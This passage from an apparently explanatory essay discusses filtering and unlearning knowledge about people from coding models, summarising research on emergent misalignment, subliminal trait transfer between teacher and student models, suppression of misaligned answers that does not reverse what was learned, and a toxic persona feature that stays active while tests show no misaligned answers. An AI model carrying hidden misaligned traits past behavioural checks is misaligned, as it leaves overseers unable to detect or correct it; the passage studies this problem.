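Many of the partner's suggestions are as concrete as "add a test for the new function", so a blind agent could follow them, just as it could follow instructions based on simulated users' complaints. ToM-SWE doesn't test a blind agent, because both of its agents are language models that learned from human text.

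### Filtering and unlearning

Developers could try to keep a coding model from knowing about people by filtering, which removes text about people before training, or by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses what it knows about them. Neither ToM-SWE nor the studies of emergent misalignment measure how removing this knowledge affects a model's programming. How much it would hurt probably depends on how developers communicate with the model. AlphaDev needed no English, but an agent that takes requests in ordinary language has to learn from text in that language, almost all of which people wrote for other people.

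A crude filter that deleted every file containing "child" or "kill" would also remove useful code, including much of the code that manages running programs. But exempting all code from the filter would leave in comments like the one about patients' complaints.

Filtering by topic may not be enough if another language model wrote the training code. Askin and colleagues describe earlier experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. In one, a model that liked owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on them came to prefer owls too. In their own experiments, misalignment passed from a teacher model to a student even when the teacher only scored text that the student had written. But the teacher and student started as copies of the same model. A blind model trained from scratch would differ from its teacher,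 so it might not pick up traits this way.

Unlearning starts with a model that already programs well, but it is hard to tell whether the unwanted knowledge is gone. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned answers by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the misaligned answers without fully reversing what the model had learned.

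Even the suppression may be less reliable than it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. A little safe advice seemed to make the model resistant to later risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again. They tested only one model, and mostly on one subject.

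Editing a model's internal representations can also backfire. Li and colleagues found the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The second model then gave more misaligned answers. Knowledge of people is much broader than misalignment and probably has no single direction to remove.

Asking the model questions about people wouldn't prove that it had learned nothing about them either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on data with only 5 per cent bad examples made the toxic persona feature more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests. A model might similarly fail every question about people while representing them internally. Overseers would need the kind of internal check that Garrabrant hoped for.

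A direct test would be to train two models of the same size, one on ordinary data and one on data with text about people filtered out, and compare them on sorting, porting, secure features and accessible web pages. If the filtered model did worse only on secure features and accessible pages, that would be roughly the loss to expect from its ignorance of people. If it also did worse at sorting and porting, models would seem to learn something from text about people that they need for programming in general.

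A model that knows nothing about users after training might still learn about them while it works. Language models can use information they read during a task without further training, and an agent that maintains the clinic's program may read comments, error reports and patients' complaints. The clinic could withhold the complaints to keep the agent from learning about patients, but a complaint may be the only sign that a reminder has reached the wrong person.
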